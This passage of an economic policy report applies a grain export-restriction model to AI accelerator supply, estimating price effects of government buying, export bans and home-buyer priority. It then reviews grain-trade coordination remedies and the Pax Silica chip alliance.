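| 1 year | $4.95 | 8% | $165 |

The service pays more for a few months and then less than it did before. Over a full year, rents would have to rise more than 13-fold to leave it worse off. The higher chip prices still cost it money, because cheaper hardware would have lowered the bill further, to about $77. If Epoch AI's estimate already includes the effect of higher chip prices on what users pay, the saving would be larger than in the table. It could also be smaller, because a benchmark in English doesn't measure how quickly good answers in Swahili are getting cheaper.

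The saving depends on the task staying the same. If the service replaces its short answers with an AI agent that needs 20 times as much computing, its bill after a year is about $3,300. It gets a better product, but it also pays the full increase in computing rent.

Falling costs help a country use last year's AI but do little to help it catch up with the leading models. With $1 million, a company trying to build such a model could rent a B200 for about 433,000 hours before rental prices rose and 202,000 after. Better methods let it do more with each hour, but its American competitors use the same methods and have far more hours.

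Some computing doesn't become cheaper as AI models improve. A conventional weather forecast or a simulation of a new material still needs roughly the same number of calculations, so if the rent for computing doubles, the bill doubles too, unless researchers can replace the program with an AI model. Cheaper AI answers also don't make phones cheaper. In the Kenyan example, the computing for each farmer costs very little, and the largest expense may be the phone needed to ask the question.

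## Applying the grain model to chips

Martin and Anderson's formula works for any good with a world price and a supply that cannot grow quickly. Accelerators fit that description for now. Amazon's chief executive said in mid-2026 that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year or the next, as Tunguz notes. The formula also requires an elasticity of demand, which nobody has measured for accelerators.

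The closest published estimate is for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied a marketplace where several companies sell access to the same downloadable models at different prices, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). When one company raised its price by 1 percent, it sold about 1.1 percent fewer tokens. Many of its customers had moved to a cheaper seller of the same model, so total demand must respond less in the short run. It may respond more over several years, as firms work out how to use AI.

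Chips are only part of the cost of producing a token. If they make up half of it, a 10 percent rise in chip prices makes tokens 5 percent more expensive. If the elasticity of demand for tokens is −1, customers would use 5 percent fewer tokens, and the elasticity of demand for chips would be −0.5. The calculations below use −0.5 as an illustration. The true short-run figure may be closer to zero, which would make every price effect larger.

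### Governments buy an extra 2 percent

If governments buy accelerators equal to 2 percent of world output, on top of existing demand, other buyers have to manage with 2 percent less. At a demand elasticity of −0.5, the price has to rise by 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 percent to reduce their purchases by that much. At −0.2 it would rise by 10 percent, and at −1.1 by less than 2 percent.

Total computing stays the same if governments use their chips as heavily as companies would. It falls by 0.7 percent if government chips do a third less work than commercial ones, and by the full 2 percent only if government chips all sit idle. The price rises by 4 percent in every case, so a price rise alone does not show that anyone is wasting chips.

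Some public purchases replace private ones, which limits the price increase. If half of the government's chips went to users who would otherwise have rented from a cloud company, the price would rise by 2 percent. The increase would be larger if the government's orders alarmed companies into buying more than they needed. If they bought 3 percent more, the price would rise by 10 percent, mostly because of these extra purchases.

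An extra purchase of this size would disturb the rice market far more than the accelerator market, because 2 percent of world rice output is more than a quarter of the rice in trade. A few companies sell nearly all accelerators, and they sell worldwide, so the effect is spread over more buyers. Long-term contracts partly offset this. If contracts fixed the price of half of all purchases, price transmission would be 0.5, and the rest of the market would face a rise of 8 percent.

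### A government bars one large buyer

Suppose a government bars sales to a country that would have bought 10 percent of the world's accelerators, and the factories keep running at full capacity. The other buyers, who would have bought 90 of every 100 chips, will buy all 100 only if the price falls by about a fifth. The formula gives 22 percent, or 19 percent if the elasticity stays at −0.5 all along the demand curve. The fall is relative to what the price would have been without the ban, so it can happen while prices are rising.

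A grain export ban keeps grain at home, where people eat more of it than they would at the world price, which leaves less for everyone else. American chip controls on China have the opposite effect because the chips stay on sale to almost every other country.

The gains and losses also differ. A grain-exporting country can profit from a moderate export tax because foreigners pay more for the grain it still sells. In the chip example, the sellers ship the same number of accelerators for about a fifth less, and the remaining buyers benefit from the lower price. In the American case, much of that benefit would go to American cloud companies at Nvidia's expense.

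The price falls less if the barred country finds another way to get chips. If half its demand returned through smuggling and rented data centres, the price would fall by about 10 percent. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a guest commentary, cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. It adds that ByteDance and Alibaba were using large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia. The American rule of November 2026 now restricts that kind of renting.

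### Producers serve home buyers first

The grain result holds again if a country with a large share of demand serves its own buyers first. Suppose demand has outgrown supply by 5 percent. In an open market, the price rises by 10 percent and everyone uses 5 percent less than they wanted. If home buyers can still get all they want at the old price, foreign buyers bear the whole shortage.

The size of the effect depends on the home country's share of world demand. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, while *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at 50 to 60 percent. The table uses these compute shares in place of demand shares.

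| Home buyers' share of world demand | Price rise abroad | Cut in use abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No priority for home buyers | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 40% | 20% |

Foreigners would lose somewhat less than the table suggests, because American data centres serve customers worldwide. A company in Brazil that could not buy accelerators might still rent them in Virginia.

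In practice, much of the damage would appear as delay instead of higher prices. TSMC's chief executive described demand as three times what the company can make, though some of that demand may be duplicate orders. At an elasticity of −0.5, the price would have to rise ninefold to bring demand down to supply. TSMC has not raised prices nearly that much, so it has to ration. Suppose factories can fill 80 percent of orders and three-quarters of the orders come from home buyers. If the factories fill the home orders completely, foreign buyers receive only 20 percent of what they ordered, instead of the 80 percent they would receive if all buyers were rationed equally.

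No government is known to give its own buyers this kind of general priority for accelerators. The American condition on H200 sales applies only to exports to China, but according to the Institute for Progress, it protects American orders for phone processors, gaming chips and memory as well as accelerators. It covers chips for use in the United States, so an American company's data centre abroad may not qualify.

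Priority for parts could do more harm than priority for finished chips, because an accelerator needs all its parts. Suppose South Korea kept back a tenth of the world's HBM, but companies there could not use it. If no one had spare memory, some of TSMC's logic dies would have no memory to go with them, the world would finish a tenth fewer accelerators, and their price would rise by 20 percent.

### Ageing chips and slow factories

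The formula covers a short period in which nothing wears out and no one builds a factory. Grain in a dry silo will feed nearly as many people next year, but an accelerator loses value even in its box. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that companies write off accelerators over five or six years, a period that investors dispute. At that rate, a $30,000 accelerator loses $5,000 to $6,000 in value each year in storage.

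Zhang and colleagues' estimates are for AI models, which age much faster. In the marketplace they studied, a leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96 percent in its first year, mostly because rivals released better models. A developer whose chips arrive six months late therefore risks losing much of the income it expected from its next model. This makes storing chips unattractive but gives companies a strong reason to order them early.

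A shortage can slow the ageing of chips. The Institute for Progress reports that the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. But combined sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock. Customers kept their old chips running but wanted newer ones for new data centres, probably because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia's stock of H200s did not end the shortage of newer chips, whereas the mere promise of Japan's stored rice helped to end the rice panic of 2008.

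The next harvest is never more than a year away, while a new chip factory takes several years to build. Expanding existing plants may not help much either. Samsung plans to raise its HBM capacity by nearly half in 2026, but it has only about a fifth of that market, so this would raise world capacity by about 10 percent. SK Hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

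Chip supply eventually responds to price. If a 1 percent higher price brought 1 percent more chips, the governments' extra purchases would raise the price by 1.3 percent instead of 4 percent. The rice price spike of 2007–08 ended within months. A similar spike in chips could last until new factories opened, and export restrictions would do harm throughout.

The formula also assumes that sellers accept the market price. Farmers do, because none is big enough to raise the world price alone, so an exporting country can earn more by taxing their sales. Nvidia and the main memory makers already have some power to set prices, so their governments have less to gain from an export tax than a grain-exporting country does.

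### Whether each chip for China is one fewer for others

CNAS argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. The Institute for Progress tested a version of this claim for the H200. It reasoned that making chips for China takes capacity from American buyers if the chips need the same inputs as American orders, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and American orders would otherwise have used it.

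It found strong evidence for all three for newly made H200s. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and the newer B200 contains eight of the same type, so making 100,000 H200s could delay up to 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would have had about 1.7 times the combined processing performance of the H200s. Nvidia made roughly 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, which could have delayed almost 190,000 B200s. Both delay figures are upper limits because they assume that the supply of this memory cannot grow.

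The controls cause part of that loss of computing. China can buy the H200 but not the B200, so memory used in chips for China has to go into the less efficient model. If China could buy B200s, the same memory would yield as much computing there as in the United States.

The evidence is much weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made. Few customers elsewhere were buying H200s, so selling the stock to China would have put unused chips to use. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered them at about $27,000 each, while US online prices were $30,000 to $34,000. Some American companies might have wanted them at the lower price, but large customers negotiate privately and may already have been paying less.

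The opposing claim is that controls shrink supply and split the market. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that controls cut American companies off from customers, push those customers toward Chinese suppliers and speed up China's own chip industry. Whether supply shrinks depends on how strongly chip production responds to price. The table uses the earlier example of the country with 10 percent of demand and shows what happens to every ten chips it can no longer buy.

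| Elasticity of supply | Fall in price | Chips that go to other buyers | Chips that nobody makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7% | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 | 8 |

Both claims can therefore be right, but for different years. While factories are full, the first row applies and CNAS is close to correct. Companies are now deciding what to build for 2029 and later, and a smaller market gives them less reason to build. That effect is probably weak now, because TSMC worries more about whether overall AI demand will last than about losing China.

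Splitting the market also raises costs, because chipmakers learn by producing. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that costs fell by an average of about 20 percent each time total past output doubled, across seven generations of DRAM made between 1974 and 1992. At that rate, if an industry splits into equal halves that learn nothing from each other, each half has costs 25 percent higher than the undivided industry would have had.

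An unequal split hurts mainly the smaller side. At the same learning rate, makers with nine-tenths of the output would have costs only about 3 percent higher than in an undivided market, while those with the other tenth would have costs more than twice as high. In practice the gap would be narrower, because chipmakers learn from one another. Still, this imbalance is one reason supporters of the controls are willing to accept a divided market.

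China was building a chip industry long before the controls began in 2022. ITIF itself cites an estimate that China has probably spent as much as the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, almost every year since 2014. CNAS (2025) argues that Beijing would continue this programme even if it could buy American chips freely.

China's own chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. AI Frontiers puts Huawei's output at about 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of Chinese demand, and says that Huawei's plans include no chip to match the H200 before late 2027. The controls also give Huawei customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, leaves open whether that benefit outweighs the delay the controls cause. The answer probably changes over time, since the delay comes first and the benefit of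 guaranteed customers builds up over years.

### When the aim is to deny a rival

A more basic objection to the grain model is that restrictions on grain and chip exports have different purposes. Egypt banned rice exports in 2008 to feed Egyptians, and it gained nothing from hunger elsewhere. The United States restricts chip exports so that China will have fewer chips. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, write that the controls are meant to prolong an American advantage during a critical period of AI development. If the purpose is to harm the other side, the two governments have no shared interest in lifting the restriction.

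Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains why a lead might matter more than the amount of compute a country has. More chips bring better AI products, and the revenue from those products pays for more research, so a lead can grow. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and an agreement would raise those figures to 110 and 20. Two grain importers would accept a deal that gave them both more food. A US government that cared mainly about its lead would refuse, because its advantage would shrink from 10 times China's compute to 5.5 times. Martin and Anderson's stadium has the same problem if one spectator stands up to block another's view.

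The objection is largely right about accelerators and the two rivals as long as Washington's aim is denial, but Washington has not consistently pursued that aim. AI Frontiers quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, equating winning the AI race with market share. Perry World House criticizes the administration for selling access to advanced chips for a share of the proceeds. A government that wants customers or revenue has something to bargain over, and a tax on exports restores the grain exporter's motive.

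The objection also does not apply to most other countries. Washington has not said it wants to keep South Korea, France or Brazil short of computing power. CNAS, which supports denying chips to China, warns against hoarding them from allies. If these governments start outbidding one another or reserving parts for their own companies, they can all end up worse off, as the grain model describes.

Denying chips to one country can also frighten others. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, discussing caps that Washington later withdrew, warned that countries which had accepted the controls on China might reconsider once they saw that the same controls could be extended to them. A policy that lowers the price for everyone except China could then raise it again, if enough governments respond by buying chips they do not yet need. In the earlier examples, barring a tenth of demand lowers the price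 by about a fifth, so frightened buyers would have to order an additional 10 percent or so of world output to cancel the fall. Public purchases are still far below that, but private companies could order that much.

### Oil and uranium

In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) consider oil a better comparison for chips than the more common one, nuclear technology. Private companies develop chips and AI, and both governments and businesses use them widely. Russell and McGravey want international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips, so that countries compete less fiercely for them.

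Oil resembles chips more than grain does in that industry needs it as an input. But oil and grain are used up, so a cut in supply hurts within weeks or months, while an accelerator keeps working for years. A country that can no longer buy chips can still use the ones it has, so what it loses first is growth in computing capacity. That should give governments more time to negotiate before they panic, although AI advances so fast that a year without new chips does more harm than a year without new trucks.

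Uranium is the closer comparison when the aim is to keep a technology from a rival. Sastry and colleagues point out that uranium and chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, need expensive processing and come in measurable quantities, so inspectors can track who has them. Chip supply is also more concentrated. A single company handles some steps in chipmaking, while each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

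Sastry and colleagues also describe where the comparison with uranium fails. A chip processes data, so it is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. And if a developer releases a model's weights, people can use the model with far fewer chips than it took to train it.

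## Rules, stock reporting and shared reserves in the grain trade

Governments have used trade rules, published stock figures, emergency reserves, supply contracts and cash to try to stop grain export bans from spreading. These remedies suit different problems. Reassurance can be enough in an assurance game, where governments act out of fear, but a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty or a reward. A poor importer may lack the money to buy grain, in which case open markets elsewhere are of limited use to it.

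### What exporters may do

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947 and now part of WTO law, forbids most export bans and quotas. Article XI:2(a) allows temporary ones to prevent or relieve a critical shortage of food or another essential product, as the WTO's *Agriculture* (2016) explains. GATT does not require a shortage for export taxes. Since 2021 Russia has taxed wheat exports at a rate that rises with the price, which shields Russian buyers from price increases.

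WTO judges interpreted the exception in a dispute over Chinese exports of bauxite, an aluminium ore. China argued that its annual review of the export quota made the quota temporary, and that a mineral with limited reserves could be in critical shortage. Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Rules Against Chinese Export Restrictions* reports that China lost in 2012, when the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, held that a temporary restriction must last for a limited time.

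India banned wheat exports in May 2022 and lifted the ban in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *India lifts 4-year-long ban on wheat exports* (2026). By then wheat was so cheap in India that the food secretary reportedly wanted exports to raise the price for farmers. The ban outlasted four harvests, so it is hard to defend as temporary relief from a critical shortage.

But an importer would have gained little by complaining. *Price Volatility, Export Restrictions and the Need for Transparency* (Illescas and Vicentin Masaro) describes a dispute as practically pointless because the Appellate Body has no judges. A government that loses a case can appeal and leave it undecided. Even when the Appellate Body had judges, the bauxite dispute took more than two and a half years, far longer than the 14 months that India's 2023 ban on white rice exports lasted.

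Article 12 of the WTO's *Agreement on Agriculture*, in force since 1995, adds duties for food. A government that restricts exports under the shortage exception must consider importers' food security, notify the WTO in advance and consult any affected member that asks. Developing countries are exempt unless they are net exporters of the food in question. But a government can consider importers' needs and still restrict exports, and Illescas and Vicentin Masaro note that there is no penalty for ignoring these duties.

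Governments gave few notices of export restrictions between 2008 and 2011, although many were imposing them, and far more from 2020. Most still came too late to serve as a warning. Mamun (2023), of IFPRI, found notices for 15 recent measures, of which only three arrived in advance or on time. The longest gap between a restriction and its notice was 245 days. The average was 70 days, slightly less than the time the price of Thai rice took to double in 2008.

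The share of restrictions that governments failed to report is less certain. Mamun lists 140 measures but classes only 44 as unreported by WTO members. Some governments also had no duty to report, because they were exempt or had used a tax.

In November 2026 the WTO's agriculture committee reviewed 20 new notices, none about export restrictions, according to the WTO's *Members review trade trends for farm products, agricultural policies, discuss food security* (2026). Governments may have had little to report, though one member complained that they had left almost a third of the questions from the previous meeting unanswered. Importers cannot rely on this system for reassurance, and it does not punish exporters that cheat.

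### Why import tariffs have ceilings and export taxes mostly do not

Governments had promised maximum tariffs, known as bindings, on 35 percent of farm products before the trade negotiations of 1986–94, and on all of them afterwards. The WTO describes these negotiations as an exchange of concessions, in which each government opens its own market to get its exporters into others. Grain was cheap for much of that period, and the United States and Europe were paying subsidies to get rid of their surpluses. Exporters wanted customers, and few importers worried that sellers would refuse to sell to them.

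Countries that joined the WTO later had less choice over export taxes, because existing members could set terms for their entry. China agreed in 2001 to abolish export taxes on all but 84 products. Ukraine promised to cut its export taxes gradually when it joined in 2008, and Russia accepted ceilings on them for about 700 products in 2012. These limits apply only to taxes, so these countries can still ban exports under the shortage exception.

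Tariff ceilings limit how much importers can protect their farmers when food is cheap. When prices soar, importers cut tariffs, and no rule stops them. Most exporters can tax their exports as heavily as they like. Both actions lower the trade-barrier factor in Martin and Anderson's formula, so governments can cause much of the damage in a price spike without breaking WTO law. A stricter rule for exporters alone would not stop importers from adding to the spike.

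WTO members remain divided over whether to tighten the rules. At a meeting on 23 November 2026, some wanted clearer and stronger limits on export restrictions, while others wanted developing countries to remain free to use them, according to the WTO's *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026). Members also disagree about whether to link these limits to a proposed safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs when imports surge or become cheap.

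Importers could agree to limit import barriers when food prices are low in exchange for exporters agreeing to limit export restrictions when prices are high. Each side would then have something to lose by cheating, which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires. No such bargain is close. Glauber's *State of the Agricultural Negotiations and Prospects for Progress at MC14* describes a March 2026 draft declaration for a ministerial conference in Cameroon that mainly committed members to keep negotiating.

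### An exemption for food aid

The clearest new rule protects the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that delivers food aid. In 2011 the G20, a group of large economies, pledged not to restrict food that the WFP buys for humanitarian use (quoted in Laborde 2023, *Exempting Export restrictions for the LDCs*). World Trade Organization members did not adopt the same promise until June 2022.

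The WTO decision exempting World Food Programme (WFP) food purchases from export restrictions also says that it does not prevent governments from protecting food security at home under WTO rules, according to IICA's *Ministerial decision on world food programme food purchases exemption*. Before ministers adopted the decision, Kanth (2022), in *WTO*, reported complaints that paragraphs of the draft conflicted. A government that wanted to stop a WFP shipment could cite the provision on domestic food security against the exemption.

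Exporters can easily keep this promise because the WFP buys so little. In 2021 it bought about 4.4 million tonnes of food, equal to roughly 1 percent of the grain that countries trade in a year. The exemption gives the agency no extra money, so if the world price rises by half, a budget that bought three tonnes buys only two.

Laborde discusses extending the exemption to all purchases by the least developed countries. That would help a country whose neighbours stop selling, as Afghanistan's did in 2008. But traders might buy grain in the name of an exempt country and resell it elsewhere. And if exporters still limited their total sales, the exempt purchases would leave less grain for other importers.

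In June 2022, a month after banning wheat exports, India proposed a different exemption, which would let governments sell each other grain from public stocks in a humanitarian crisis (Nandi, *WTO MC12*). This could feed people quickly, but importers would depend on the exporting government's goodwill.

### Counting the world's grain

The G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011 to reduce fear of shortages. Its secretariat, based at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome, tracks wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Ten times a year, AMIS publishes estimates of production, use, trade and stocks, along with crop conditions, prices and changes in trade policy. It can also convene senior officials in a Rapid Response Forum, but it owns no grain and cannot stop a country from banning exports.

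The pandemic was a favourable test for AMIS, because stocks were ample and it could report this. Vietnam suspended new rice export contracts in late March 2020, allowed a limited quantity in April and removed the limits on 1 May. Russia capped its grain exports only until the end of June. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers transparency about markets and policies essential for avoiding panic buying. Transparency probably helped in 2020, but the ample stocks would have calmed importers somewhat anyway, and the US Department of Agriculture was already publishing monthly stock estimates.

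In 2022 reassurance was much less effective. AMIS called an emergency meeting on 5 March, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Food Security Portal's *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum* lists Russia, Ukraine, Argentina and Indonesia among the countries attending. AMIS urged governments to keep food trade open. Within eight weeks all four countries had imposed new restrictions or higher taxes on some food exports, although Ukraine was at war and Indonesia's main measure concerned palm oil, which AMIS does not cover. India, which is not on the published list of those attending, banned wheat exports that May.

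Drechsler (2023), the manager of AMIS, accepts in *AMIS enhancing food market transparency and policy coordination* that the system cannot prevent food prices from surging but argues that it can help limit a crisis. *Role of international price and domestic inflation in triggering export restrictions* examines four food crises between 2007 and 2022 and finds that domestic inflation predicts export restrictions better than international commodity prices do. AMIS does not influence domestic inflation, so a government facing public anger over prices may restrict exports even if it trusts the figures on world stocks.

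Stock figures can be badly wrong. In November 2018 the US Department of Agriculture raised its estimate of China's maize stocks by about 150 million tonnes, after China revised years of harvest data. That is nearly as much maize as the world trades in a year. Large stocks can also be falsely reassuring if their owner would never export them.

### A reserve equal to one day's rice

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), China, Japan and South Korea signed an agreement in 2011 to create an emergency rice reserve. They have earmarked 787,000 tonnes for it, according to The Star's *Asean plus Three strengthens rice reserves for potential climate crisis* (2025). China pledged 300,000 tonnes, Japan 250,000 and South Korea 150,000. The ASEAN countries together pledged only 87,000, of which 29,000 came from the big exporters Thailand and Vietnam.

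The members eat roughly 270 million tonnes of rice a year, so the whole reserve would feed them for about one day. Most of it is earmarked rice, which the agreement by ASEAN Plus Three (2011) defines as rice that each government voluntarily designates for emergencies. This rice stays in national stocks, so in a panic an importer would have to trust the owner to release it as promised.

The reserve has worked on a small scale as disaster relief. ASEAN reports that it helped victims of Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines in 2013. After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, it delivered 3,500 tonnes of rice within two weeks, enough for about 100,000 people (Paramasivan, *ASEAN Plus Three-led Agency Releases Strategic Reserve Rice To Myanmar*).

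Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, puts total releases since 2011 at nearly 50,000 tonnes. That is a tenth of what the Philippines sought in a single tender in April 2008. Releases in 2024, when India's rice restrictions were in force for most of the year, came to 5,622 tonnes. These were donations to disaster victims and poor people, so they reached people who could not buy food but had no noticeable effect on the market price. South Korea had supplied 60 percent of all donations by the time of a council report by APTERR (2024), the body that runs the reserve.

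A larger reserve might calm a panic, as the prospect of Japan offering its rice did in 2008. But Japan had about 1.5 million tonnes, nearly twice the regional reserve, and needed only one other government's consent to do so.

### Why there is no world reserve

After the crisis of 1972–74, governments tried to agree on a much larger system. In 1975 the United States proposed reserves of 30 million tonnes of wheat and rice, which countries would hold separately and manage by common rules. The talks collapsed in 1979. Governments could not agree on how much to store, what prices should trigger purchases and releases, or how much help poor countries should get with the cost.

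Exporters wanted the reserve to buy grain early enough to support farm prices, while importers wanted it to release grain before prices rose far. Every country would have benefited from lower prices in a crisis whether or not it had paid for storage, so each government had a reason to leave the expense to others. At an illustrative price of $200 a tonne, 30 million tonnes of grain would tie up $6 billion, plus the cost of storing it for years between emergencies. Importers also could not be sure that a country holding the grain would allow its export.

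Economists revived the idea after 2008. One proposal combined a small physical reserve with a fund that would sell grain futures when speculation seemed to be driving up prices. The G20 instead chose AMIS and supported a small humanitarian reserve in West Africa.

National stocks are the usual alternative, but some countries hold far more than others. Glauber reports that the least developed countries and poor net food importers together own less than 5 percent of the world's maize, rice and wheat stocks. India holds large stocks and supplies about a third of world rice exports. Other exporters fear that countries will sell subsidised stocks abroad, which is one reason WTO members have argued for more than a decade over how governments may buy grain for storage.

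### Contracts, loans and cash

Long-term supply contracts can reassure an importer, and the United States honoured one even during a serious dispute with the buyer. In 1975 it agreed that the Soviet Union could buy up to 8 million tonnes of grain a year without further permission. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled about 17 million tonnes of additional sales but still allowed the 8 million. By contrast, Vietnam delivered only about half of what it had promised the Philippines for early 2008.

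Importers can also let exporters down. In January 2024 Vietnam agreed to make 1.5 to 2 million tonnes of rice a year available to the Philippines for five years. In September 2025, when rice was cheap, the Philippines suspended most rice imports to protect its farmers. Gouel's model predicts that importers will be tempted to defect when prices are low.

Contracts shift a shortage onto buyers without contracts. Suppose contracts cover 60 percent of an exporter's normal sales, and a bad harvest cuts the amount it can export by a fifth. If it honours every contract, its other customers receive only half their usual amount. Those customers may then panic, so contracts fully calm a market only if nearly all importers have them.

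Loans help an importer that can find grain but cannot pay for it. When WTO members completed their farm agreement in 1994, ministers accepted that poor food importers might need help from international lenders. In September 2022 the International Monetary Fund opened a temporary lending facility for countries with urgent needs from the food crisis. Ukraine borrowed about $1.3 billion through it, and Malawi about $88 million.

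Such a loan could have helped Bangladesh in 2008. After Indian sellers raised their price, Bangladesh needed only about $60 million more to buy the remaining 400,000 tonnes, though the money would not have freed the trucks stuck at the border. Loans also let poor importers bid against one another, which raises the world price somewhat, but a smaller share of the grain then goes to rich importers.

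Governments can protect poor consumers with cash transfers instead of insulating domestic prices from world prices. Indonesia did something similar with fuel in October 2005, when it more than doubled subsidised prices and began paying about $10 a month to some 19 million households. Many recipients were not poor, but the programme showed that a large developing country could start payments quickly.

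Cash transfers have to keep up with food prices, however. In 2008 Ethiopia raised the daily cash wage in its main public works programme from 6 birr to 8, but grain prices rose much more, and many participants asked for food instead. Cash transfers make governments less tempted to cheat by insulating their domestic markets from world prices, but they help less when a government fears the anger of middle-class shoppers.

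### Restrictions before and after 2011

The table compares restrictions by the same exporter on the same grain, before and after the G20 created AMIS.

| Exporter and grain | Earlier restriction | Later restriction |
|---|---|---|
| India, wheat | February 2007 to September 2011 (55 months) | May 2022 to August 2026 (51 months) |
| India, rice | October 2007 to September 2011 (47 months) | July 2023 to September 2024 (14 months) |
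| Vietnam, rice | February to June 2008 (about 4 months) | Late March to end of April 2020 (5 weeks) |

All three later restrictions were shorter than the earlier ones, though India's wheat ban was only slightly shorter. India's later rice ban was also narrower, since it left out parboiled rice. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and they don't cover governments that restricted exports in only one of the periods.

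Restrictions were about as widespread in 2022 as in 2007–08. At the peak in late May 2022, measures by 23 countries affected almost 17 percent of world food and feed exports, measured in calories (Glauber, Laborde and Mamun 2023, *Food export restrictions have eased as the Russia-Ukraine war continues*). Illescas and Vicentin Masaro count 61 countries with export bans on some farm or fertiliser product that year. Their count includes bans by New Zealand on butter and by Italy on sauces, which probably reflect sanctions on Russia rather than attempts to keep food at home.

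The restrictions affected less trade by early 2023, but many remained. By December 2022 governments had introduced 78 restrictions on food, feed and fertiliser exports since the invasion, and 57 were still in force, according to WTO figures in Just Food. The number in force later reached 75. It was still 70 in November 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *WTO Notes Uptick in Trade Restrictions From G20 Nations* (2024).

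Differences in supply explain the record of export restrictions at least as well as the new institutions do. Few exporters followed Russia's ban in 2010, before AMIS existed, because importers could buy American wheat. In 2020 stocks were again ample, and most restrictions ended quickly. In 2022 restrictions spread widely after war cut off a major exporter, even though AMIS was fully active.

Vietnam's quick reversal in 2020 is the best evidence that AMIS helped, since fear had driven its ban in 2008 and good information was available the second time. But a new harvest coming in and exporters eager to sell it could also explain the reversal. The increase in notices to the WTO since 2020 is easier to credit to the rules, because governments would have little other reason to send them.

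## Coordination over chips and compute

Governments have agreed to even less coordination on chips than on grain. No international body publishes figures on stocks of accelerators, no group of states keeps a common reserve, and little besides general trade law limits export bans. The closest thing to a coordinating body is Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China.

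### Pax Silica

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean also counts Taiwan as part of the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. With Taiwan included, the members are home to Nvidia, ASML, TSMC and all three main memory makers, so they could guarantee each other's supply with little outside help.

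*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains no quantities, no shared stocks and no limit on export restrictions. It comes closest to promising supply when signatories say of AI technology that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It covers overcapacity and dumping, which are problems of oversupply, but not how to share chips in a shortage. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) calls the declaration non-binding, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds no new semiconductor policies in it.

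Membership gives little protection. Less than a year after Singapore signed, BIS included it among the five countries whose local companies need an American licence for advanced accelerators.

The group took up the memory shortage in spring 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, told Nikkei Asia that the shortage was "a key priority" (reproduced in MacDailyNews, *Trump admin looks to ease memory chip crunch with supply chain bloc*, 2026). His example of a joint project was a 4,000-acre industrial hub on the Philippine island of Luzon. Bean expects the hub to suit chip packaging, mineral refining and other manufacturing. That could help with later shortages, but the present one comes from a lack of clean rooms for making DRAM wafers. The hub was still a proposal in late November, when President Marcos was defending it against local protests (Ayeng, *Marcos Defends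 Pax Silica Initiative Amid Protests Over Tarlac AI Hub*, 2026).

Members of Congress did not seem to know of any wider plan. In a letter published in July, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department for its strategy on the memory shortage (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Pax Silica has little public money so far. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that the United States has committed $50 million in foreign aid to PaxPass, a system for moving AI goods through ports more quickly. A single new memory plant in South Korea costs about 500 times as much. Bean also describes a planned investment fund involving Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, but finds few tangible results after the June summit beyond a training scheme with Stanford University and the PaxPass pilot in Panama.

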